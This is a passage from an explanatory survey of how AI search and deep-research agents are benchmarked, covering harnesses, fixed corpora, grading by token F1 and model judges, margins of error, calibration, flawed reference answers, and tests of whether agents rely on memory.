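The oldest of these approaches returned about 26,000 tokens per search to GPT-5.4, compared with about 3,400 for CORE. Tongyi's model did worst in Tongyi's own harness. The small Qwen model in the best harness beat GPT-5.4 in the worst one. Vuong and colleagues designed the winning harness. It also had a ranking step that the others lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using snippets. But a separate test with the Tongyi model suggests both parts of the design help. The model scored 62.6% with passage search alone, 70.8% with ranking and snippets added, and 80.1% with the full harness.

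GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than GPT-4.1 scored when given all the evidence. That benchmark is now close to saturated too, at least for a strong model in a good harness.

### Fixed corpora and the live web

A fixed corpus makes experiments like these possible, but the one in BrowseComp-Plus has a much higher share of relevant documents than the web. With 830 questions and about six evidence documents each, roughly one document in twenty is evidence for some question.

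Chen and colleagues tested whether the corpus's small size matters by adding millions of ordinary web pages. They describe the enlarged corpus as about ten times larger, but its 9.8 million documents are nearly 98 times the original number. Qwen3-32B's score with the neural search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while its score with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. The tools ranked in the same order, and the team concluded that the small corpus is adequate. However, the neural tool's lead shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 1.7, and both agents in this test were too weak for the results to show much about strong ones.

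Li and colleagues found a much larger effect for their command-line agent. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the corpus to 200,000 documents lowered its score by 13.6 points and more than doubled its tool calls. At 400,000 documents it scored only 37.5%. A method that outperforms others on BrowseComp-Plus can therefore do poorly on a larger collection that is still tiny compared with the web.

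Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues addressed the problem by moving existing questions to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. Nobody chose its contents with the questions in mind. The team checked that the collection supported every clue and that no other answer fitted. The set includes only 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, more than half of them reworded or otherwise changed. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of these correctly using BM25. On an earlier set of 57 questions over the same collection, Vuong and colleagues report 50.9%, 56.1% and 68.4% for GPT-5.4 in the three harnesses. The harnesses rank in the same order as on the small corpus, but the gap between the best and worst is wider.

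Some evidence suggests that agents can be tested on a good stored copy of web pages instead of the live web. In *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), which used 89 research tasks, agents searching a large set of stored pages performed about as well as agents on the live web.

*DR Tulu 2* compares agents trained with live search and agents trained in a simulated search environment. The team built simulations for general web search, finance and science. For each, an agent explored a set of documents and wrote questions from what it found. The team then predicted which searches another agent would try when answering those questions, and downloaded the results once. A small model scored 27.5% on average before training, 35.4% after training with live search, and 38.2% after training in simulation. The searches cost $4,548 with live search and $17.52 in simulation, and the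 average wait for search results in each run fell from 186 seconds to 0.8.

Both trained agents took their final tests on the live web, so search skills learned in simulation do carry over. But an agent might still score differently in the two settings, which is what matters for evaluation. Simulated search worked better for training when it used pages gathered for the purpose than when it used a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which did use a local copy of Wikipedia, found that training with live search improved accuracy by 1.88% but took 13 times as long.

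An artificial environment can also change how an agent behaves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes simulated search results that deliberately withheld details. Agents trained on them went from opening 2.5 pages per run to 4.0, while agents trained on real search results dropped from 2.5 to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. The agents trained on simulated results scored higher on WideSearch, a test of collecting many items (50.3% against 45.6%). A developer might want agents to open more pages, but a tester who built such an environment would be rewarding behaviour that is often unnecessary on the real web.

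Fixed corpora are therefore better for finding out which part of an agent causes a change in its score. Live tests come closer to what a user would experience, but only on the day of the test and with the search service used.

### Separating the skills

Even with a fixed corpus, one accuracy figure doesn't show what an agent is bad at. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that reports four aspects of each run separately. It has 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent starts from one paper and has to follow citations to one or two others that contain the answer. About 311 papers are within two citation steps of the starting paper.

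The agent has seven tools and strict limits: 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points to spend on tool calls. Reading a section of a paper costs five points, so an agent can read at most six. If it reaches a limit before answering, the question counts as wrong. The four measures are:

- Search: the share of questions for which the agent read at least one section of every paper containing the answer.
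- Synthesis: the share of those questions that it then answered correctly.
- Tool use: the number of tool calls per turn, which shows whether the agent works step by step or does several things at once. A higher number isn't necessarily better.
- Resource use: the tokens, turns and points spent, and how often the agent ran out of each.

The table gives results for six of the 19 models. The search and synthesis columns cover the questions that need two papers.

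| Model | Search | Synthesis | Calls per turn | Ran out of tokens | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 97.0% | 1.05 | 4.4% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 1.25 | 6.7% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 89.1% | 1.32 | 3.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.1% | 86.1% | 1.01 | 2.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.1% | 64.4% | 1.01 | 27.7% | 54.7% |
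| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.3% | 46.5% | 1.33 | 1.0% | 41.3% |

Opus and Sonnet have nearly the same accuracy, but Opus found both papers much more often. Gemma and MiniMax found the papers about equally often, but Gemma was nearly twice as likely to answer correctly once it had found them. Gemma would benefit from better search, while MiniMax mainly needs to improve at combining information from the papers it finds.

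Models from the same company often behaved alike. After opening a wrong paper, the two Claude models usually wrote a note to themselves (82% of the time for Opus and 70% for Sonnet). The OpenAI models mostly switched to another tool or read another unhelpful section. Two older small models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B, submitted an answer more than 60% of the time. No model went straight from a wrong paper to a right one in more than about 7% of cases.

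AgentHop only partly separates search from synthesis. Gemini 3 Pro's results imply that it answered about 57% of questions correctly when it had not read all the necessary papers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It may have worked some answers out from abstracts, from one of the two papers or from memory. GPT-5.3 Codex answered 48.6% of the questions correctly with no tools, 79.3% when it could follow citations but not search by keyword, and 82.5% with every tool. AgentHop therefore tests navigation through a citation network more than keyword search.

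Token limits also affect the results. Gemini 3 Flash ran out of tokens on more than a quarter of its AgentHop runs, where its limit was one-fiftieth of what Anthropic gave Opus 5 on BrowseComp. Its AgentHop score therefore measures how well it performs on a small budget, and a larger budget might have changed its rank.

AgentHop and BrowseComp scores were only weakly related across the ten models that had both, with a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that AgentHop measures a distinct skill. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to about 0.8.

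### How much is chance?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent that scores 90% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the margin is about 1.7 percentage points either way.

The margin for the difference between two such agents is about 2.3 points if we treat their results as independent. The top six entries on the Steel.dev leaderboard range from 92.2% to 90.1%, so this calculation can't reliably separate first place from sixth. Scores on smaller sets are much less precise. The margin is about 8 points for GPT-6.1 Sol's 85.0% on 80 questions, and 12 points for GPT-5.4's 68.4% on 57. Li and colleagues used 100 questions to compare five ways of managing an agent's record.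 Scores ranged from 69% to 77%, and they concluded that a moderate amount of forgetting works best. Each score has a margin of more than 8 points, so that pattern could easily be chance.

Two agents usually answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question can give a much smaller margin of error than treating their scores as independent. Both tend to get the easy questions right and the hardest ones wrong, and these questions don't affect the difference in their scores. If one agent alone is right on b of the n questions and the other alone on c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

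Take GPT-6 Astra's lead of 1.1 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, which amounts to 14 questions. The number of disagreements isn't public, but two invented cases show why it matters:

| Questions only Astra got right | Questions only Sol got right | Difference and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13 | 1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 77 | 63 | 1.1 ± 1.8 points |

The lead is probably real in the first case, but it could be luck in the second. The totals are the same in both, so a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell which applies.

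Li and colleagues publish the counts for their two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6. One was right on 176 questions that the other missed, and the reverse happened on 76. That gives a difference of 12.0 points with a margin of error of 3.7, slightly more than the 11.0-point difference the paper reports. Ignoring the pairing would widen the margin only to about 4.2, because the two versions disagreed so often.

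Pairing was more important for AgentHop, where each model's synthesis score covers only the questions for which it found the papers. A model that finds only the easy papers could score well on synthesis for that reason alone. Park and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models on questions where both had found the papers. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 200 questions were shared, too few to rank several of the models in the middle.

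An agent's accuracy also varies from run to run. When Park and colleagues repeated the whole test three times, the standard deviation of accuracy was under one point for two models but 3.1 points for Gemma 4 31B. Neither calculation above fully captures this variation, which only repeated runs can measure. More runs would not correct for a difference in setup, however. Using several agents raised Claude Mythos 5's BrowseComp score by 5.3 points, about three times the margin of error for a score of 90%.

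## How are short answers graded?

An answer can be right without matching the reference word for word, so a grader needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. The simplest rule is exact match, which usually converts both texts to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles such as "the", then scores 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the answer has s words, the reference has g words and c words appear in both, then precision P is c/s, recall R is c/g, and

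F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2c/(s + g).

Suppose the reference is "Marie Skłodowska Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Curie". Exact match is 0. Both of the agent's words are in the three-word reference, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, still report token F1 for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, where most answers are a few words long. Their agents put the final answer between special tags, so the surrounding text doesn't count against them. But comparing words can go badly wrong even with short answers:

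| Reference | Answer | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Skłodowska Curie | Marie Curie | Yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| Marie Curie | Pierre Curie | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,800 to 7,000 feet | 1,800 to 2,000 feet | No | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,800 to 7,000 feet | About 550 to 2,130 metres | Yes | 0 | 0.22 |

The wrong elevation in feet gets more than three times the credit of the right one in metres.

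### Asking a model whether two answers match

Newer benchmarks mostly use a model judge to decide whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, calls its version an equality checker and publishes the prompts in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. *First-step Evaluation Report* reproduces part of the prompt for another such judge, used for Humanity's Last Exam, and Hazy Research, a Stanford group, has published code for a similar one.

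1. The harness fills a template with the question, the reference answer and the agent's full response.
2. The judge copies the final answer out of the response.
3. The judge compares this extracted answer with the reference. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. It replies "yes" if the two match, allowing a small margin of error for numbers, and "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.
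4. The judge also records how confident the agent claimed to be, and enters 100% if the agent gave no figure.

For the Colorado question, the judge would extract "about 550 to 2,130 metres" from the response and compare it with "1,800 to 7,000 feet". It should reply "yes".

Because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem, it can be much weaker than the agent. Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* uses o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, to grade the latest systems. But the judge will reject a correct answer if the reference is wrong. The prompt also doesn't define "small margin", and Scale Labs warns that grades in cases like this may vary with the judge and prompt.

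Some graders also control for the order in which the judge reads the answer and the reference. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a method that runs the judge twice, swapping the two texts, and averages the scores.

### How well judges agree with people

The share of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything will agree with an accurate person 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

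κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if both graders kept their overall rates of "yes" and "no" but assigned those verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

Model judges do well on questions with clear factual answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators graded answers from four models, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with them on 90% to 93% of answers (kappa 0.82 to 0.88). The judge ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but scored them 1.4 points higher on average. The gap was largest for its own answers, at 2.0 points, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

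A cheaper judge may do almost as well. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, used Qwen3-32B as its judge. On 300 answers, Qwen3-32B agreed with human verdicts 92.7% of the time and with GPT-5.4 92.8% of the time, so replacing one model with the other would change about one verdict in 14. The score would change less if some of those changes cancelled out.

Correct answers are harder to grade when they differ from the reference answer. On *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.8. But the judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of those that matched it. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a vote among several would correct fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent.

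Judges can also be too lenient, particularly when they award partial credit. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a student policy chatbot for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average score was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from human graders, and agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.14).

### What judge errors do to a score

If a is the agent's true accuracy, n the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

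observed score = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f.

If a judge rejects 3% of right answers (n) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (f), an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 87.8%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 32.6%. The two errors cancel when the agent's true accuracy is f/(n + f), which is 62.5% here. Above that accuracy, the judge rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones, so the score is too low, and a perfect agent would score 97%. Below it, the score is too high.

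The ranking stays the same if the judge's error rates are equal for every agent, but they may not be. Suppose a second agent is right 91% of the time but phrases its answers unusually, and the judge therefore rejects 6% of its correct answers. It would score 86.0% and rank below the agent with 90%.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives real error rates for a judge of legal questions:

| | People: right | People: wrong |
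|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of about 0.74. But people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%, so the reported score was about ten points too low. The judge rejected 15.0% of the answers people accepted (n in the formula) and accepted 3.2% of those people rejected (f). Many of the answers it rejected were consistent with the reference but less specific. A developer could therefore gain several points by making the model's answers more detailed, without making it any better at law.

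### Grading a list

Some questions ask for every item that meets a condition. The grader can score these with the same F1 formula, counting items instead of words. If an agent returns 12 items, 9 of which are among the 10 in the reference, precision is 9/12 = 0.75, recall is 9/10 = 0.90 and F1 is 18/22, or about 0.82. All-or-nothing grading would give the same answer a score of 0.

F1 discourages long lists of unlikely guesses, but it still rewards including some uncertain items. Adding an item with probability p of being right changes the expected F1 from 2c/(s + g) to 2(c + p)/(s + g + 1), which is higher whenever p is more than half the current F1. The agent in the example would therefore gain, on average, by adding any item with more than a 41% chance of being right. A person relying on the list might prefer to leave out items that are more likely wrong than right.

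### DeepSearchQA

The best-known list benchmark, *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents find everything they should. It has 900 handwritten prompts from 17 fields. About 65% ask for a set of answers and the rest for a single one. For example, one prompt asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data from 2023.

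Unlike single-answer puzzles, these prompts require the agent to collect facts from several places, recognise when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when the list is complete. Most prompts name a date or a fixed source so that the answer won't change. Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the reference answer, and the team resolved disagreements and removed ambiguous prompts.

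Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge. It marks each expected item as found or missing, then lists any extra items in the response. The scorer calculates F1 for each prompt and averages the results. It also puts each response into one of four categories:

- Fully correct: every expected item and nothing else.
- Fully incorrect: no expected items.
- Partially correct: some of the expected items, with or without extras.
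- Correct with extraneous answers: every expected item, plus at least one wrong one. Asked which states border Maine, an agent might answer "New Hampshire and Vermont", when only New Hampshire does.

Kaggle, a Google company that hosts the leaderboard, ran the tests for the paper:

| System | Fully correct | Fully incorrect | Correct with extras | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 81.9% |
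| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 50.7% | 4.2% | 40.2% |

GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on fully correct answers but lower on F1, because GPT-5 more often found nothing. Model rankings can therefore depend on which measure is used.

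Google released the benchmark in December 2025 together with the agent that came first on it (*Build with Gemini Deep Research*). The agent led GPT-5 Pro by 0.9 points in fully correct answers, well within the margin of error of about 3 points on each score. On a subset of 200 prompts, Gupta and colleagues report a pass@1 of 67.2% and a pass@8 of 85.7% for fully correct answers.

Scores have since risen sharply. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model brand, listed F1 scores of 95.0% for its own Kimi K3, 94.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. These F1 scores leave little room for improvement, but complete lists are still harder for models to produce. The earlier Kimi K2.6 had an F1 of 92.5% but gave fully correct answers to 83.0% of the prompts.

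OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) uses only all-or-nothing grading. OpenRouter sells access to models and search services, and its test compares search setups. The models see only excerpts of pages and have no code tools, so they score lower than full agents. The best result in August 2026 was 77.0%, from Claude Opus 5. With Perplexity's search service, Claude Opus 5 scored 38.9% with one turn, 64.7% with five and 76.5% with 25. With a different service, Exa, it scored 70.5% with 25 turns.

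One of OpenRouter's sample runs shows how strict this grading is. The question was which universities appear near the top of three rankings, and the reference answer lists five. The agent found Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford, so it scored 0, whereas its F1 would have been 0.57.

Results from different testers may not be comparable even when they use the same formula. Google DeepMind's documentation for the dataset, *DeepSearchQA*, warns that changing the judge or its prompt will probably change the results significantly, but NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher* uses GPT-4o as its default judge.

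WideSearch, from ByteDance, also tests how well agents collect information from many sources. On LLM Stats' WideSearch leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 scored 80.8%, Kimi K2.5 79.0% and Qwen3.6 Plus 74.3%. ByteDance sells language models, and Perplexity, which publishes the WANDR benchmark, sells a research agent. A company can easily build a test around what its own product does well, though selling a product doesn't in itself make a company's tests unfair.

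### Confidence and declining to answer

An agent that is often wrong is less of a problem if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. To measure this, testers ask for a confidence figure with each answer, as BrowseComp-Plus does, and compare it with the results. They sort the N answers into groups of similar confidence. If group b has n_b answers, average confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, then

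calibration error = √(Σ (n_b/N)(acc_b − conf_b)²).

Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The first group is 75% correct, so the agent is overconfident by 15 points there, while the second group is perfectly calibrated. The calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.15²), or about 11.6%.

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, so they were nearly always confident and wrong. The current leader on Scale Labs' page has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next two models have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. A user could rely far more on the confidence figures of the model with the 20% error.

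Calibration error has two weaknesses. An agent that always claims 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time has an error of zero, even though its confidence scores don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Also, the judge for Humanity's Last Exam records 100% confidence when it finds no score in a response, so a model that omits the score will look overconfident.

An agent can also decline to answer, but plain accuracy gives no credit for this, so guessing can only help its score. DeepSearchQA counts a claim that no answer exists as fully incorrect, and OpenRouter scores refusals as zero.

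AA-Omniscience, a test of models' knowledge without search, scores hallucination separately. Artificial Analysis counts how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on the remaining 40, for a hallucination rate of 100%. The second guesses wrongly on 10 and declines to answer 30, for a rate of 25%. Their accuracy is the same, but most people would rather use the second. Among the search benchmarks described so far, only WebDetective scores refusals in a similar way.

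### When the reference answer is wrong

If a share e of the reference answers is wrong, an agent that is always right can score at most 1 − e, even with a perfect judge. Min and colleagues found 4 faulty references among 100 HotpotQA questions, which would limit such an agent's score to about 96%.

Difficult benchmarks are especially likely to contain wrong reference answers because their questions are chosen for being ones that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam received over 70,000 submissions and kept for review the roughly 13,000 that leading models failed. Almost any model will fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. If 2% of the submissions had wrong answers and all of them passed this filter, they would make up about 11% of the remaining questions, and expert reviewers would have to catch them.

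Some errors remained. The organisers paid the public to report them and removed the questions with confirmed errors before settling on 2,500 questions in April 2025. A later audit by experts and models confirmed only 641 questions as correct in its first round. The rest can't all have wrong answers, because the leader on Scale Labs' page matches the reference on about 1,370 questions. At least 729 of the unconfirmed questions therefore have a reference answer that a model can reach.

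The same reasoning applies to BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues dropped 436 of its 1,266 questions when they built BrowseComp-Plus, mostly because the evidence was incomplete. But the best system now misses only about 99 of the 1,266, so agents must be able to find the answers to most of the dropped questions, unless they had already seen them. It is unclear how many of the 99 misses are the agent's own errors. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect agent graded by the judge from the earlier example would score 92.4%, close to the best system's 92.2%.

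Asking experts to check every answer may not solve the problem. In *DeepFact* (2026), unassisted experts judged checkable claims in their own fields with only 60.8% accuracy. *DeepFact* proposes treating reference labels as provisional and revising them whenever someone produces better evidence. The Center for AI Safety similarly keeps correcting Humanity's Last Exam in a version called HLE-Rolling, which researchers can move to once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". The September 2026 update of HLE-Rolling also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the original.

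## Do agents find the answers or already know them?

An agent could score well on BrowseComp because it is good at finding obscure facts, or because its model already knows many of them and only uses the web to check them. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tried to separate these explanations with three experiments on existing benchmarks. It concluded that agents depend heavily on what they already know, and introduced a new benchmark built from facts too recent for the models to have learned.

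### Answering without search

The team tested six models without tools, giving each four attempts at every question. On BrowseComp, closed-book pass@4 ranged from about 20% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. With search, MiniMax's pass@4 rose by 28.5 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 49.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, search added fewer than ten points for three of the six models.

*REDSearcher* (2026), which describes the harness the team used, recommends this gain as a better measure of search skill than the final score. But the gain favours models that know less, because questions a model already answers correctly without search can't add to it.

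Allowing four attempts inflates the closed-book scores. If the attempts are independent, MiniMax's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 13.7%, if it was equally likely to get each question right, to 44.5%, if it got the same questions right every time. But BrowseComp answers are too obscure to guess by luck, and an agent with search tools only has to think of the right candidate once, because it can then look it up. The four attempts are therefore a reason to doubt that MiniMax knew 44.5% of the answers, but not that memory gives agents a large head start.

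### Searching when the evidence is missing

For the next experiment, the team used BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed corpus and labels for the documents that support each answer. They deleted those documents from the search index, leaving only irrelevant pages and misleading hard negatives.

| Model | No search tool (pass@4) | Search without the evidence (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
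| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The team argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing, and that these agents mainly use search to confirm their guesses. But the result is also evidence against the idea that agents rely on memory, because an agent that did would have ignored the useless pages and kept its closed-book score.

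The corpus may have caused much of the fall, since an agent searching the real web rarely finds only near misses. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested the effect of misleading pages by generating small fictional internets and removing the questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the remaining questions correctly with ordinary search results, but only 18.2% when one false article appeared at the top of the first results, even though the true sources were still available. The hard negatives in BrowseComp-Plus are ordinary web pages, not articles written to deceive, so we expect each one to do less harm.

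The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) provide some evidence of how much this matters in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They deleted the answer passages for 557 older questions from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Claude Opus 5.5 still answered about 41% of the questions correctly from memory, compared with 54% to 58% when the passages were available. When a prompt told it to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, its correct answers fell to 22% on one question set and 29% on the other, while its wrong answers fell by only two and six percentage points. Changing the instructions can therefore remove many correct answers without changing what the model knows.

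It may be better for an agent not to answer in this situation. Chandradevan and colleagues and *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) both treat declining as the right response. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant whose accuracy fell to 4% when the papers containing the answers were missing. The assistant declined to answer 80% to 92% of the time, as its developers wanted. Pass@4 would show this as a steep drop in performance, because it scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

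The experiment shows that search results can lead agents to abandon correct answers. It provides much less information about how often agents rely on memory when the evidence is available.

### Where the search queries come from

The team also traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page. The share rose above 60% in later rounds.

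This is partly because BrowseComp describes its answers without naming anything, so the agent has to propose candidates. An expert researcher would also start from a few likely possibilities and check each one. The rise in later rounds may also be partly a selection effect, because runs that find a good lead early tend to finish early.

However, an expert's hunches are useful only in a field the expert knows. If an agent succeeds by testing good hunches, its score on familiar subjects may not predict its score on unfamiliar ones, which are the team's main concern.

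Agents also often ignored good evidence. When a search returned a supporting document, its information appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, ranging from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. The rates are per retrieval rather than per question, so an agent could ignore two supporting documents, use a third and still answer correctly.

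*EchoSpec* (2026) reports more favourable results. In its tests, up to eight pages repeated an answer that conflicted with the primary source. With eight such pages, agents adopted the repeated answer 25% to 34% of the time if they had retrieved the primary source, and 70% to 85% of the time if they hadn't. The agents' main problem was that they stopped searching too soon.

### Questions about the last 90 days

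The *LiveBrowseComp* team wrote 335 questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days, so that agents couldn't answer from memory. They began with six regularly updated databases covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They removed well-known events, which models may quickly learn through later training, and facts that might still change, such as box-office totals. The news database shrank from 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

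Human annotators turned the remaining events into questions. To qualify, each annotator had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. In one example, the agent has to name a film about diaspora and the search for home whose director also plays the lead. One of its two production companies is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

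Each question then had to pass three checks, with three people working independently on each check and a fourth reviewing their results:

- **Correctness and uniqueness.** Verifiers followed the evidence from page to page. Four models with search tools also attempted each question eight times, and the verifiers dropped the question if any alternative answer fitted every clue.
- **Difficulty.** The team dropped a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.
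- **Recency.** Verifiers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they could replace them all.

Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. With search, scores fell well below those on BrowseComp. The figures here are averages over four attempts, not pass@4:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
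| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The fall ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 points across all 11 models and averages 28.6, although the paper describes it as roughly 25 to 40 points.

The team also emphasises that the rankings changed. GLM 5.1 dropped from fourth to seventh, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. But the same three models lead both tests, and the rank correlation between the tests is 0.74. With 335 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points, enough to reorder the top five models by chance. DeepSeek v3.2's BrowseComp score is also identical to the one that *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took from the developer's report, so it may come from a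 different harness. That would make the most striking change in the ranking unreliable.

### How much of the fall does memory explain?

To check whether the new questions were just harder, the team asked a separate group of people to attempt questions from both benchmarks, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the new questions aren't harder for people, though they could still be harder for agents.

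A rough calculation shows how much of the fall comes from answers the models already knew. If a model knows a share k of the answers and finds a share s of the rest by searching, its score is k + (1 − k)s. On *LiveBrowseComp*, k is close to zero, so the score should be about s. Taking the closed-book pass@4 as k gives these predictions:

| Model | Predicted LiveBrowseComp score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
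| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.2% | 38.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 58.3% | 33.9% |

Known answers account for all of MiniMax's fall, but less than half of the fall in the other three. The calculation overstates the role of memory, because pass@4 is higher than the share of questions a model can answer from memory in a single attempt.

Partial knowledge could explain the rest. A model that can't name a college may still have background knowledge about which countries and decades to consider. Models also lack this background for very recent, obscure facts, so this explanation would support the team's argument. But all the agents used the same search service, and if it covers new and obscure pages poorly, scores would fall for a reason unrelated to memory. Running the same questions with several search services would help separate these explanations.

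Other benchmarks of recent facts show why the team also chose obscure ones. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) contains questions about major news events from the last two months of 2025. Models without internet access still answered 3.5% to 21.5% of them correctly, sometimes by sensible guessing. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several guessed the CIA because of its history of covert operations.

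Wang and colleagues used AI agents to write 800 questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. On the English half, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with search and 9.0% without it. Low scores partly reflect the test's limit of 40 tool calls. At its highest effort setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, but it scored 34.5% at a lower setting.

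### Invented worlds

Another way to rule out memory is to ask about things that don't exist. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, made two versions of the same collection of 6,290 documents, based on facts from Wikidata. One version uses real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The documents link to each other in the same way and the 1,200 multi-hop questions need the same reasoning, so any difference in score should come from what the system already knows about the real names. The team calls this difference the knowledge advantage:

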